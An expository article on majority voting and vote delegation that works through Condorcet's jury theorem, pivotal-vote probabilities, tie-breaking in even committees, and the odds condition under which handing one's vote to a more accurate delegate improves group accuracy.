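# How the chance of casting the deciding vote determines whether delegation improves majority decisions

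## Majority decisions, accuracy and delegation

Many group decisions concern questions that have a right answer nobody in the group knows for certain, such as whether a defendant is guilty or whether a recession is coming. Groups usually decide such questions by majority vote. Some voting systems also allow delegation, in which a member gives her vote to somebody she considers better informed, and this delegate casts it together with their own. Advocates of delegation expect it to improve decisions because it removes weak judgements and gives strong ones more weight.

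That expectation can fail. In a group of five voters, one is right 65 per cent of the time, another 70 per cent, and the other three 60 per cent each. If all five vote, the majority is right with probability 0.734. If the first person gives her vote to the second, who then casts two votes, the probability drops to 0.720, even though the second person is the better judge. With other accuracies, the same delegation helps a great deal. Whether it helps depends on who tends to be right when the vote is close.

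### Origins and uses

Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, proposed a kind of transferable vote in *The Principles of Parliamentary Representation* (1884). In a district that elects several members, a popular candidate collects more votes than he needs, and Dodgson wanted him to be able to pass on the surplus so that it wasn't wasted. Each vote was to become the candidate's "absolute property", to use, transfer or leave unused. This differs from modern delegation because, as Behrens (2017) points out in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy*, the candidates moved the votes and ordinary voters never decided an issue themselves.

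In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a scheme in which each voter either represents himself or picks a representative, whose weight (the number of votes a person casts) equals the number of people who picked him. In *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, Miller (1969) suggested that citizens approve all legislation directly or through a proxy. He imagined a computer console in every home and wanted voters to be able to withdraw a proxy from one hour to the next. Around 2002 the computer scientist Bryan Ford added the rule that a delegate may delegate further. These schemes are now called liquid democracy. On each issue, a voter may vote or delegate, and may take back a delegated vote.

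The best-documented political trial of vote delegation took place in Germany's Pirate Party, which adopted a platform called LiquidFeedback in 2010. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) analysed the platform's complete records from August 2010 to November 2013, which cover 13,836 registered users, 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals, and 14,964 delegations. Users could delegate their votes on everything, on one subject area or on a single issue. Most voters received no delegations, while 38 people had more than 100. Many users went inactive after a quarrel in the party over these "super-voters". Google tested delegation internally for three years on minor communal decisions, and some American mutual funds now let investors choose between voting and leaving the vote to the fund's managers.

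Most of the money that delegated votes control today belongs to decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. Their members hold tradable tokens and vote, usually in proportion to their holdings, on how to run a piece of blockchain software and spend its treasury. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 large DAOs in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. These DAOs vote often but turnout is low, and most allow delegation so that small holders can have some influence through a delegate who follows the details. Holders who delegate keep their tokens and can revoke the delegation, but in nearly all cases they must give all their voting power to one delegate. As a result, delegated voting power is often concentrated in a few delegates. In *Systematizing DAO Governance*, Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) measured 52 DAOs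 and found that the largest delegate held a median of about 42 per cent of all delegated voting power and the ten largest about 98 per cent.

A token vote may partly reflect conflicting interests, and the choice of a party programme is partly a matter of taste. The theory below deals with the part of such decisions that can be right or wrong.

### The model

A group chooses between two alternatives, exactly one of which is right regardless of what the group decides. Each voter privately judges which one is right, and a voter's accuracy is the probability that this judgement is correct. The delegate has accuracy *p*, the voter who may delegate has accuracy *q*, and each of the other voters has accuracy μ. Decision quality is the probability that the election picks the right alternative. Under direct voting, every voter casts exactly one vote and nobody delegates or abstains. In the opening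 example, *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.65 and μ = 0.6, and decision quality under direct voting is 0.734.

These calculations rely on several assumptions. Each voter's accuracy is at least one half, which is a weaker assumption than it seems, since anyone who knew she was wrong more often than right could reverse her judgements. A voter is equally accurate whichever alternative is right, and each alternative is initially equally likely to be right. A fair coin settles ties. All voters want the group to choose correctly, so decision quality also measures how well the rule serves each of them.

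Judgements are also independent, meaning that once we know which alternative is right, learning that one voter erred gives no information about whether another did. This is a strong assumption, because people who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading report.

The last assumption is that people vote sincerely, each for the alternative she believes to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, note that writers long took this for granted because they thought people who all want the correct result have no reason to misreport their views. In the 1990s, David Austen-Smith, Jeffrey Banks and others showed that they sometimes do. The problem does not arise in the symmetric model described here. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, use a very similar set-up and show that a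 person who votes can do no better than follow her own judgement. Her remaining strategic choice is whether to vote or leave the decision to others.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for letting everyone vote rests on a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if judgements are independent and all voters have the same accuracy, above one half, then the probability that the majority is right increases with group size, counting odd sizes only, and approaches 1 as the group grows.

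If each voter is independently right with probability 0.6, three voters reach the right decision with probability 0.648. This is the sum of the probability that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) and the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). Five voters reach the right decision with probability 0.683. When two voters join the first, they change the result only if both disagree with him. The probability that he is wrong and they correct him is 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.144, and the probability that he is right and they overrule him is 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the gain from adding them. Each later pair of voters likewise matters only if the existing group is split by a single vote.

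Group sizes are restricted to odd numbers because adding one more voter to make the size even does not improve accuracy. For example, two voters of accuracy 0.6 agree on the right answer with probability 0.36 and disagree with probability 0.48, in which case a coin toss to break the tie is right half the time. Their overall accuracy is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.600, the same as that of one voter.

Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that a majority of 100,000 voters, each with an accuracy of only 0.51, would choose correctly with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They reasonably take this as grounds to doubt the theorem's premises, especially the assumption that votes are independent. The theorem's more modest claim, that larger groups do better than small ones, holds under weaker assumptions.

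Equal accuracy also matters, and delegation can help when voters differ in accuracy. If one voter has accuracy 0.9 and two have accuracy 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.792, so the best judge would do better alone. Jacob Paroush showed in 1998 that if each new member is sufficiently less competent than the last, a majority's reliability can fall towards that of a coin toss as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this result in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*. Simple majority rule is the best possible rule when all voters are equally accurate. When they are not, the best rule gives more votes to the better judges, and voters can produce such unequal weights themselves by delegating.

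### What a delegation gains and loses

When a voter delegates, her weight falls from one to zero and the delegate's rises by one, so the total number of votes stays the same. Both of the delegate's votes go to the alternative that the delegate judges to be right. Models differ in how they handle delegated votes. Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023), in *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, allow a delegate to pass votes on and treat votes caught in a loop of delegations as abstentions. Mooers and colleagues let voters delegate only to known experts and assign each delegated vote to one of them at random. These differences are irrelevant for a single transfer between two people.

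The gain from delegation is that a better judgement counts twice. In the group of three above, one of the weaker voters can give her vote to the voter of accuracy 0.9, who then holds two of the three votes and decides alone. The probability of a correct decision rises from 0.792 to 0.900.

Delegation also has a cost in accuracy, because it removes one independent judgement from the count. The delegator's own view, with an accuracy of 0.65, was worth something. It does not reach the delegate either, because Mooers and colleagues rule out communication between voters. The loss would be smaller if a delegator could tell her delegate what she thinks, since the delegate could then take it into account.

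In the group of five, the delegator and her delegate vote alike 56 per cent of the time under direct voting. When they do, they are right with probability 0.81, because independent agreement makes the shared answer more likely to be right. The rest of the time their votes cancel and the other three members decide. After the delegation, the two votes always agree, but they are right with probability only 0.70. Majority rule gives them the same weight as two independent judgements that agree, although they reflect only one person's judgement.

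The more people delegate, the more this matters. Suppose one voter has accuracy 0.7 and four have accuracy 0.6. Direct voting gives a decision quality of 0.717. If all four delegate to the most accurate voter, it falls to 0.700, because that voter alone decides the outcome. Mooers and colleagues conclude that delegation can improve a decision but that voters must use it sparingly. Dhillon and colleagues describe the same trade-off and add that its net effect depends on exactly how the voters behave.

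### Pivotal choices

Delegating a single vote usually doesn't change the result. If four of five voters are right, the majority will be right whether or not one of them delegates to another. A choice is pivotal when it changes the result, given what everyone else does. *Group Incentives and Rational Voting* (2011) starts from the usual definition, in which a voter is pivotal if her ballot shifts the victory from one side to the other. This definition compares voting one way with voting the other, but a voter deciding whether to delegate, or whether to vote at all, faces a different comparison.

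In the group of five, suppose that the delegator's own judgement is right. Her choice can matter only if the other four people split two against two, which can happen in two ways.

| How the other four judge | She votes as she judges | She votes the other way | She abstains | She delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate right; one of the other three right | 3–2, right | 2–3, wrong | 2–2, coin | 3–2, right |
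| Delegate wrong; two of the other three right | 3–2, right | 2–3, wrong | 2–2, coin | 2–3, wrong |

Her sincere vote is pivotal in both rows compared with voting the other way. It is also pivotal in both compared with abstaining, but the effect is half as large, because abstention leaves four votes tied and a coin toss gives the right result half the time. Compared with delegating, it is pivotal only in the second row, because in the first row the delegate agrees with her and casts her vote as she would have. If her own judgement is wrong, the table becomes its mirror image.

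In the general definition given in the appendix to Mooers and colleagues' paper, a voter is pivotal relative to delegation if the choice between voting and delegating changes the group's decision, which requires a delegate who disagrees with her. She is pivotal relative to abstention if her ballot breaks or creates a tie. The two are easy to confuse because abstaining also gives other people influence, and *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) even treats abstention as delegation to whoever still votes. But an abstainer strengthens all the remaining voters in proportion to the votes they already have, while a delegator strengthens one person.

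Delegators and delegates disagree fairly often in practice. Kling and colleagues compared how pairs of Pirate Party members had voted before one delegated to the other. The two had voted the same way on 61 per cent of the proposals on which both had voted, compared with 51 per cent for two members picked at random. On the remaining 39 per cent, delegation would have reversed the delegator's vote. That reversal changes the outcome only if the other votes are close enough. In the second row of the table, the delegator and two others outvote the delegate and one other by three to two, and delegation reverses the score.

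## How often one ballot decides an election with equal votes

The chance that one ballot decides an election depends on how the others vote, and is easiest to calculate under direct voting. Suppose one voter has accuracy *q* and all the others have accuracy μ. The chance that her ballot decides the result then depends on the number of other voters, their accuracy, and whether the total number of votes is odd or even.

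### Odd electorates

In an electorate of 2*k* + 1 voters, each voter has 2*k* fellow voters. Because 2*k* is even, their votes either tie or give one side a lead of at least two. One ballot cannot overturn such a lead, so a voter decides the election exactly when the others tie.

To find the chance of a tie, pick any *k* of the others. The probability that these *k* are right and the remaining *k* are wrong is μᵏ(1 − μ)ᵏ. The number of ways to pick them, written C(2*k*, *k*), is the number of different groups of *k* that one can form from 2*k* people. The chance of a tie, T, is therefore

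T = C(2*k*, *k*) × (μ(1 − μ))ᵏ.

With five voters and μ = 0.6, each voter is joined by four others, so *k* = 2 and T = 6 × 0.24² = 0.346. Each ballot therefore decides the election more than a third of the time.

T also measures how much one voter's accuracy matters to the group. Her accuracy affects the decision only when the others tie, and the group is then right with probability *q*. Raising *q* by one percentage point therefore raises decision quality by T percentage points, or about a third of a point in the group of five. If she stayed away, a coin would settle the tie and be right half the time, so her vote adds T × (*q* − ½) to decision quality.

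If everyone's accuracy rises at once, these small effects add up. Galam (2017), in *Geometric vulnerability of democratic institutions against lobbying*, calculated how steeply a group's decision quality rises with its members' accuracy near one half. For 101 voters the slope is 8.04, which is 101 times the tie chance of 0.080. Raising all 101 voters' accuracy from 0.50 to 0.51 therefore lifts decision quality from 0.50 to about 0.58.

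### Even electorates

In an electorate of 2*k* voters, the 2*k* − 1 others cannot tie, so a voter can affect the outcome only when one alternative leads by a single vote among them. The leader still wins if she votes for it, but if she votes for the other alternative, the result is a tie, which a coin toss decides. Switching her vote therefore changes an alternative's chance of winning by one half, whereas in an odd electorate whose other voters tie, it changes that chance from zero to one.

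Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a definition of voting power that covers both cases. A voter's power is the amount by which an alternative's chance of winning rises if she votes for it instead of against it. In an odd electorate this equals T. In an even one it is half the probability that the others are one vote apart, which is

C(2*k* − 1, *k*) × (μ(1 − μ))ᵏ⁻¹.

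For any one of four voters with μ = 0.6, the other three split two to one with probability 3 × 0.24 = 0.72. Each voter's power is half that, or 0.36.

That is slightly more than the 0.346 of a voter in a group of five. An even number of voters halves a ballot's effect in a close election, but close elections are about twice as likely, because a lead of one for either side among the other voters counts as close. Power in a group of 2*k* equals power in a group of 2*k* + 1 divided by 4μ(1 − μ). The two are equal if μ is one half and differ by about 4 per cent if μ is 0.6, where power is 0.0108 with 100 voters and 0.0103 with 101.

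### Adding one voter or two

Parity makes a more visible difference to decision quality. Take groups of three, four and five, all with accuracy 0.6.

| Voters | Majority for the right alternative | Tie | Majority for the wrong alternative | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.648 | – | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.346 | 0.179 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 0.683 | – | 0.317 | 0.683 |

A fourth voter adds nothing to the chance of a correct decision, and a fifth adds 0.035. The fourth changes the result only if the first three split two to one and she sides with the minority, which produces a tie settled by a coin toss. She turns a wrong decision into a coin toss with probability 0.288 × 0.6 = 0.173 and a correct decision into one with probability 0.432 × 0.4 = 0.173, so the gain and the loss cancel.

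They cancel at every size. Start with an odd group of 2*k* + 1 voters of accuracy μ and add one voter of accuracy *q*. She helps if *k* members are right and she is too, and she does harm if *k* + 1 members are right and she is wrong. Each of these events moves the chance of a correct decision by a half, and the two have probabilities

C(2*k* + 1, *k*) × μᵏ(1 − μ)ᵏ⁺¹ × *q* and C(2*k* + 1, *k*) × μᵏ⁺¹(1 − μ)ᵏ × (1 − *q*).

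Subtract the second from the first, halve the result, and the change in decision quality is

½ × C(2*k* + 1, *k*) × (μ(1 − μ))ᵏ × (*q* − μ).

This is zero if *q* = μ. Ben-Yashar (2022) proved the same condition in *An application of simple majority rule*: one more voter improves an odd group of equals only if she is more accurate than its members. Adding a fourth voter of accuracy 0.7 would raise the quality of the group of three from 0.648 to 0.684, while adding one of accuracy 0.55 would lower it to 0.630, even though she is right more than half the time.

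The reason lies in how much evidence a narrow lead contains. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, went back to a formula of Condorcet's. If all voters are equally accurate, and each alternative was equally likely to be right beforehand, a majority that leads by *m* votes is right with probability

μᵐ / (μᵐ + (1 − μ)ᵐ).

The probability that a majority is right depends on its lead, not on how many people voted. List's example compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously with a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493. If each juror is right with probability μ = 0.6, the larger jury's verdict is more reliable, at 0.997 against 0.992, because it has a lead of 14 rather than 12. For a lead of one, the formula gives μ, so the majority is exactly as likely to be right as a single member. If a newcomer of the same accuracy disagrees with that majority, the evidence is balanced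 and a coin toss is as good as any other way of choosing.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Royalty, 2025) gives the example of a friend who reports a coin flip and tells the truth 80 per cent of the time. Adding a second such friend does not improve the guess. The programmer Nolen Royalty found this in a simulation and at first suspected a bug. The two friends agree 68 per cent of the time, and when they do they are right 94 per cent of the time. Somebody betting on the coin could use that information to stake more when they agree, but the extra confidence does not help somebody who only has to choose between heads and tails.

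Two additional voters do improve an odd group. As in the step from one voter to three, they matter only if both oppose a one-vote lead. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves Condorcet's theorem by comparing the probability that they correct the group with the probability that they wrongly overrule it. The difference is

C(2*k* + 1, *k*) × (μ(1 − μ))ᵏ⁺¹ × (2μ − 1),

which is positive whenever μ is above one half. For three voters at 0.6 it is 3 × 0.0576 × 0.2 = 0.035.

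This gain is also equal to T × (μ − ½), where T is now the chance that the enlarged group's other 2*k* + 2 members tie. The whole of decision quality breaks down this way. Write T₁ for the chance that two voters tie, T₂ for the chance that four do, and so on. A group of 2*k* + 1 equals then has decision quality

½ + (μ − ½) × (1 + T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ).

When μ = 0.6, the first three terms are 1, 0.48 and 0.346, which give a decision quality of 0.683 for five voters. The infinite series sums to 1/(2μ − 1), which is 5 here, and decision quality reaches 1. Condorcet's limit thus comes from summing the chances that successive voters cast the deciding vote.

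The newcomers need not be as accurate as the existing members. According to Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's *Are Two Better than One?*, two newcomers always help a group with an odd number of members if the product of their odds exceeds the odds of its most accurate member, where the odds of a probability *x* are *x*/(1 − *x*). Suppose every member has accuracy 0.7 and the newcomers have 0.6 and 0.65. The product of the newcomers' odds is 1.5 × 1.86 = 2.79, and each member's odds are 2.33, so the pair helps at any odd group size even though it lowers average accuracy. Adding the pair to three members raises the chance of a correct decision from 0.784 to 0.796. Two newcomers who agree can outweigh a one-vote lead because the lead carries only one member's worth of evidence, even if that member is more accurate than either of them.

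### How the chance falls as the electorate grows

The tie formula is awkward for large groups, but a standard approximation, C(2*k*, *k*) ≈ 4ᵏ/√(π*k*), makes its behaviour plain:

T ≈ (4μ(1 − μ))ᵏ / √(π*k*).

If μ is one half, the numerator is 1 and T falls as 1/√(π*k*), so quadrupling the electorate halves the chance of a tie. For any other μ, the numerator is a number below 1 raised to the power *k*, and T falls exponentially. At μ = 0.6 that number is 0.96, so every two additional voters cut the chance of a tie by about 4 per cent.

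| Voters | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.55 | μ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.368 | 0.346 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| 1,001 | 0.025 | 0.00017 | 3.4 in 100 billion |

Raising voters' accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 hardly changes the chance that one ballot decides the election in a group of five, but in a group of 1,001 it lowers that chance from one in 40 to practically zero. When the other 1,000 people vote with accuracy 0.6, the right alternative leads by 200 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 31, so a tie is more than six standard deviations from the expected result. At accuracy 0.5, the expected lead is zero and a tie is the most likely single result, although many others are almost as likely.

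Philosophers and economists who write about the value of voting often express the same relationship in terms of a candidate's expected lead. A 2012 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, *on the probability of being decisive*, summarises an influential formula from Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky's 1993 book *Democracy and Decision*, in which the chance of being decisive falls slowly with the number of voters and much faster with the expected lead. If *m* = 2μ − 1 is that lead as a share of the votes, then 4μ(1 − μ) = 1 − *m*², and T shrinks roughly as e to the power −*km*², apart from the square root. Doubling the lead changes the exponent as much as quadrupling the electorate. But the chance falls slowly with size only when the lead is close to zero. With a lead of 20 per cent, going from 101 voters to 1,001 divides the chance by about 300 million.

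Similar patterns hold for elections with three or more alternatives. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, studied common voting rules for such elections under a model in which voters' tendencies can be arbitrary and only the noise in their votes is independent. Depending on the rule and the voters' tendencies, the chance of a tie is zero, falls exponentially with the number of voters, or falls as a power of that number. Xia also notes that a voter's chance of deciding is nearly the same as the chance of a tie in an election with one vote fewer, which is how T arises here.

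Finding the row and column of the table that describe a real electorate requires data. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) write in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* that calculations of voting power have usually treated votes as coin flips, which means μ = ½. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-flip model on American and European elections and rejected it. In their data, the chance of casting the deciding vote fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters, as one expects if nobody knows μ in advance.

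A ballot is most likely to decide the election when μ is one half, but then it is no better than a coin flip. When μ is far above one half, each voter's judgement is good but rarely decides the election. The last voter in an odd group of *n* equals raises decision quality by T × (μ − ½), where T is the chance that the others tie. This gain is largest at μ = ½ + 1/(2√*n*). For 101 voters, it peaks at an accuracy of about 0.55, where the last voter adds 0.0024, compared with 0.0010 at 0.6.

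The rarity of close splits also affects the candidates a committee votes on. *Committee Size and Incentives in Political Selection* (Rivas, 2026) models candidates who can spend effort to make each member more likely to support them. The effort changes the result only if the rest of the committee splits evenly, which is less likely in a large committee, so candidates there have less reason to make an effort. A large committee is better at telling which candidate is stronger, but its candidates may have made less effort.

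### Even-sized committees and broken ties

Most work on jury theorems assumes an odd number of voters. For example, *More, better or different?* (2024) assumes odd groups and adds that the results also hold for even ones, given a tie-breaking rule such as a fair coin toss. Ben-Yashar wrote her article because she found that the literature avoided even committees, although many real committees have an even number of members.

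Real elections sometimes end in ties, and the ways of settling them vary. Xia cites Alabama's election code, under which a sheriff breaks a two-way tie for a county office by drawing lots in front of the candidates. When Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr tied in the electoral college in the 1800 presidential election, the House of Representatives took 36 ballots to choose between them, and the Twelfth Amendment followed.

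Legislatures and courts often treat a tie as a defeat for the proposal. Keith Dougherty and Julian Edward (2009) showed in *Odd or Even* that when a proposal needs the votes of more than half of all members, an odd-sized assembly is more likely to pass it than a neighbouring even-sized one. Decisions of American appellate courts from 1940 to 1984 supported this result. In the table of small groups, if the proposal is right and everyone has accuracy 0.6, three members pass it with probability 0.648, four with probability 0.475 and five with probability 0.683.

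Galam points out that a group of four has the same chance of electing a given candidate as a group of three if a fair coin breaks ties, but not if the coin is biased. In the symmetric model, however, a biased coin doesn't change decision quality. If ties always go to the status quo, four voters of accuracy 0.6 choose correctly with probability 0.821 when the status quo is right and 0.475 when the proposal is right. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.648, the same as with a fair coin. Favoring the status quo replaces some wrongly passed proposals with wrongly rejected ones. This would affect quality if one alternative were more likely to be right from the start, or if one kind of mistake were worse.

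A committee could also adopt a rule that never produces a tie. With an even number of voters, no such rule can treat both alternatives alike and also ignore who cast which vote. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026), in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules*, asked whether a tie-free rule can still give all voters equal influence. One of their measures of influence was the Banzhaf index, a voter's chance of deciding the outcome when all others vote by fair coin flips. Equal influence on this measure is possible for every number of voters except 2, 4 and 8.

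In their example, six voters can split three to three in ten ways. Under the rule, one trio is the designated winner of each split, and every voter belongs to five of the ten winning trios. If one of four voters instead gets a casting vote to break ties, her index is ¾ and everyone else's is ¼.

None of this improves decisions if the voters are equally accurate. A tie between equals contains no evidence for either side, so the casting vote and the winning trio are right half the time, like the coin. Six voters under the rule of trios do exactly as well as five under majority rule. Feld and Grofman (1984) make the equivalent point in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* that an even group is as accurate as it would be with one more member who guesses at random. Adding any member who is better than chance therefore improves an even group, even if she is less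 accurate than everyone already in it.

Feld and Grofman mention voting again until the tie breaks, instead of tossing a coin. On the assumptions used here, this would help a good deal. Four voters of accuracy 0.6 who vote until one side wins are right with probability 0.475/(0.475 + 0.179) = 0.726, compared with 0.710 for seven voters in one ballot. But the calculation assumes that everyone makes a new, independent judgment each time. People who look at the same evidence again will mostly repeat their votes and tie again.

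If the members' accuracies differ, the parity result holds only on average. Ben-Yashar proved that dropping a randomly chosen member from an even committee leaves its expected decision quality unchanged. Berend and Sapir (2003), in *Monotonicity in Condorcet Jury Theorem*, had already proved a more general result that includes this one. As a random subcommittee drawn from a larger committee grows, its expected decision quality rises with each step from an even to an odd size and stays level with each step from an odd to an even one. For a committee with accuracies 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, one or two random members are right with probability 0.78, three or four with probability 0.886, and all five with probability 0.943. The three best members alone reach 0.972, so a committee that knows who its best judges are can do better than one that picks at random.

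Knowing which member is most accurate also helps settle ties. A group of three voters with accuracy 0.6 and one with accuracy 0.7 chooses correctly with probability 0.684 if a coin flip settles ties. Dropping one of the weaker members at random raises this to 0.696. Giving the best member the casting vote raises it to 0.720, because her side of a two-two split is right more often than the other side. This is equivalent to giving her two votes out of five.

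## What changes when one voter hands over a vote

The casting vote in that group of four gave the best member extra weight without taking a vote from anyone else. With delegation, the extra vote has to come from another member. If one of the three members of accuracy 0.6 hands her vote to the member of accuracy 0.7, decision quality rises from 0.684 to 0.698, less than half the improvement from the casting vote.

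In other groups the same transfer does harm. To find out when, it helps to look only at the elections whose result it changes.

### The elections a transfer can change

Let D be the number of votes for the right alternative minus the number for the wrong one, counting everyone except the delegator and the delegate. The transfer can change the result only if the delegator and the delegate would vote differently. In that case their votes cancel under direct voting, and the margin of the whole electorate is D. After the transfer the delegate casts both votes, and the margin becomes D + 2 if the delegate is right and D − 2 if the delegate is wrong.

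Two votes overturn only a narrow lead. These are the possible results in a group of five in which the two disagree, with the votes for the right alternative first:

| Votes of the other three | Direct voting | After the transfer, delegate right | After the transfer, delegate wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 4–1, right | 5–0, right | 3–2, right |
| 2–1 | 3–2, right | 4–1, right | 2–3, wrong |
| 1–2 | 2–3, wrong | 3–2, right | 1–4, wrong |
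| 0–3 | 1–4, wrong | 2–3, wrong | 0–5, wrong |

The transfer changes the result when the other three voters split two to one against the delegate. The decision goes from wrong to right if the delegate is right, and from right to wrong if the delegate is wrong.

The same holds in every odd electorate. The delegate is right and the delegator wrong with probability *p*(1 − *q*), and the reverse happens with probability (1 − *p*)*q*. The change in decision quality, or gain for short, is therefore

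gain = *p*(1 − *q*) × Pr(D = −1) − (1 − *p*)*q* × Pr(D = +1),

where Pr(D = −1) is the probability that the rest favour the wrong alternative by one vote and Pr(D = +1) the probability that they favour the right one by one vote. A negative gain is a loss. The formula requires that the delegator, the delegate and the rest judge independently of one another, but the rest may differ in accuracy.

The group of three with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 provides a check. If one of the weaker members delegates to the strongest, the rest of the group is one voter, who is right with probability 0.6. The gain is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 − 0.036 = 0.108, which matches the rise from 0.792 to 0.900 found earlier.

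### What the delegate has to outweigh

Now let the rest all have accuracy μ. In an electorate of 2*k* + 1 voters there are 2*k* − 1 of them, and

Pr(D = +1) = C(2*k* − 1, *k*) × μᵏ(1 − μ)ᵏ⁻¹,

Pr(D = −1) = C(2*k* − 1, *k*) × μᵏ⁻¹(1 − μ)ᵏ.

The two expressions differ only in that one has a factor μ where the other has a factor 1 − μ. A one-vote lead for the right alternative is therefore more likely than a one-vote lead for the wrong one, by a factor equal to the odds of μ. The gain becomes

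C(2*k* − 1, *k*) × (μ(1 − μ))ᵏ⁻¹ × [*p*(1 − *q*)(1 − μ) − (1 − *p*)*q*μ],

and the bracket is positive exactly when

odds(*p*) > odds(*q*) × odds(μ).

The delegate's judgement must therefore outweigh the combined judgement of the delegator and one other voter, not just the delegator's. If the rest lean towards the delegate's alternative, it wins under direct voting anyway. The transfer changes the outcome only if the delegate and delegator disagree and the rest lean against the delegate by one vote. In the group of five, the delegate and one other voter then face the delegator and two others. The votes of one other voter on each side cancel out, which leaves the delegate's judgement against that of the delegator and one other voter.

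The condition does not depend on the electorate's size, so the same inequality applies to three voters and to 100,001. With three voters, a transfer turns majority rule into rule by one person, so the inequality is Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's condition for adding two newcomers, viewed in reverse.

The condition can be demanding. This table gives the accuracy that a delegate must exceed in an odd electorate before a transfer helps.

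| Delegator's accuracy | Rest at 0.5 | Rest at 0.6 | Rest at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.647 | 0.740 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.778 |
| 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.736 | 0.813 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.778 | 0.845 |

Choosing a delegate more accurate than oneself is enough to improve the majority's decision only if the other voters are guessing. If everyone except the delegate has accuracy 0.7, a member should keep her vote unless the delegate's accuracy is above 0.845.

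Taking logarithms turns the product of odds into a sum. The log-odds of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and the condition then reads

log-odds(*p*) > log-odds(*q*) + log-odds(μ).

Log-odds are also the voting weights that a planner would choose if she could set them freely, as Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982. Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* (1984) shows that if judgements are independent and both alternatives are equally likely to be right beforehand, weighting each person by log-odds gives the group the best chance of picking the right one. The rule works by adding up the evidence that each judgement provides. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) derives the weights from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics that the best way to choose between two hypotheses is to compare how probable each makes the evidence.

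Under these weights, a judgement of accuracy 0.7 has log-odds of 0.847 and one of accuracy 0.6 has 0.405, so the better judgement should count 2.09 times as much. In a group where everyone else has accuracy 0.6, one vote is too few for the better judge and two are nearly right. But the second vote has to come from another member, whose own judgement is then lost, and that loss may outweigh the gain from better weighting.

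### The delegate's accuracy when the vote is tied

The same condition follows from asking when the would-be delegator's vote matters. In an odd electorate, it matters only when the other voters, including the delegate, are tied. She should therefore compare her own accuracy with the delegate's accuracy in those ties. The delegate's accuracy in ties is lower than *p*.

The delegate is less likely to be right when all the votes except the delegator's are tied. In a tie, the delegate has voted against a one-vote lead among the remaining voters, and that lead is more often right than wrong. By Bayes' rule, the delegate's odds of being right in a tie are odds(*p*)/odds(μ). For *p* = 0.7 and μ = 0.6, this is 2.333/1.5 = 1.556, a probability of 0.609, so a delegate who is right 70 per cent of the time overall is right only about 61 per cent of the time when the delegator's vote matters.

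Two published proofs take this approach. Dhillon and colleagues consider a committee with one expert and otherwise equal members. They compare a member's accuracy with the expert's accuracy, given that the member's vote is pivotal. If the expert holds one vote, a member gains by delegating when the expert's judgement is worth more than two of her own, which is the odds condition with *q* = μ. Mooers and colleagues use a model in which a delegated vote goes to a random expert, and they compare *q* with the share of experts whose judgement is correct.

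Write S for the probability that all the others tie and *p*′ for the delegate's accuracy when they do. The gain is then

S × (*p*′ − *q*),

a straight line in the delegator's own accuracy.

### Five voters, worked through

Suppose a delegate has accuracy 0.7 and three other voters each have accuracy 0.6. Mooers and colleagues used nearly the same group in the laboratory, with one expert of accuracy 0.7 and four other people whose accuracies were between 0.5 and 0.7 and averaged 0.6.

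After the transfer, the delegator has no influence, so decision quality does not depend on *q*. The delegate casts two votes and wins if at least one of the other three voters agrees. If the delegate is right, this happens with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. If the delegate is wrong, the group is right only if all three others are, which happens with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. Decision quality is 0.7 × 0.936 + 0.3 × 0.216 = 0.7200.

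Under direct voting, decision quality depends on the delegator's accuracy, *q*. If *q* is 0.55, the transfer raises decision quality from 0.7006 to 0.7200. If *q* is 0.65, the transfer lowers it from 0.7337 to 0.7200. The transfer makes no difference when *q* is 0.609, the delegate's accuracy in tied elections.

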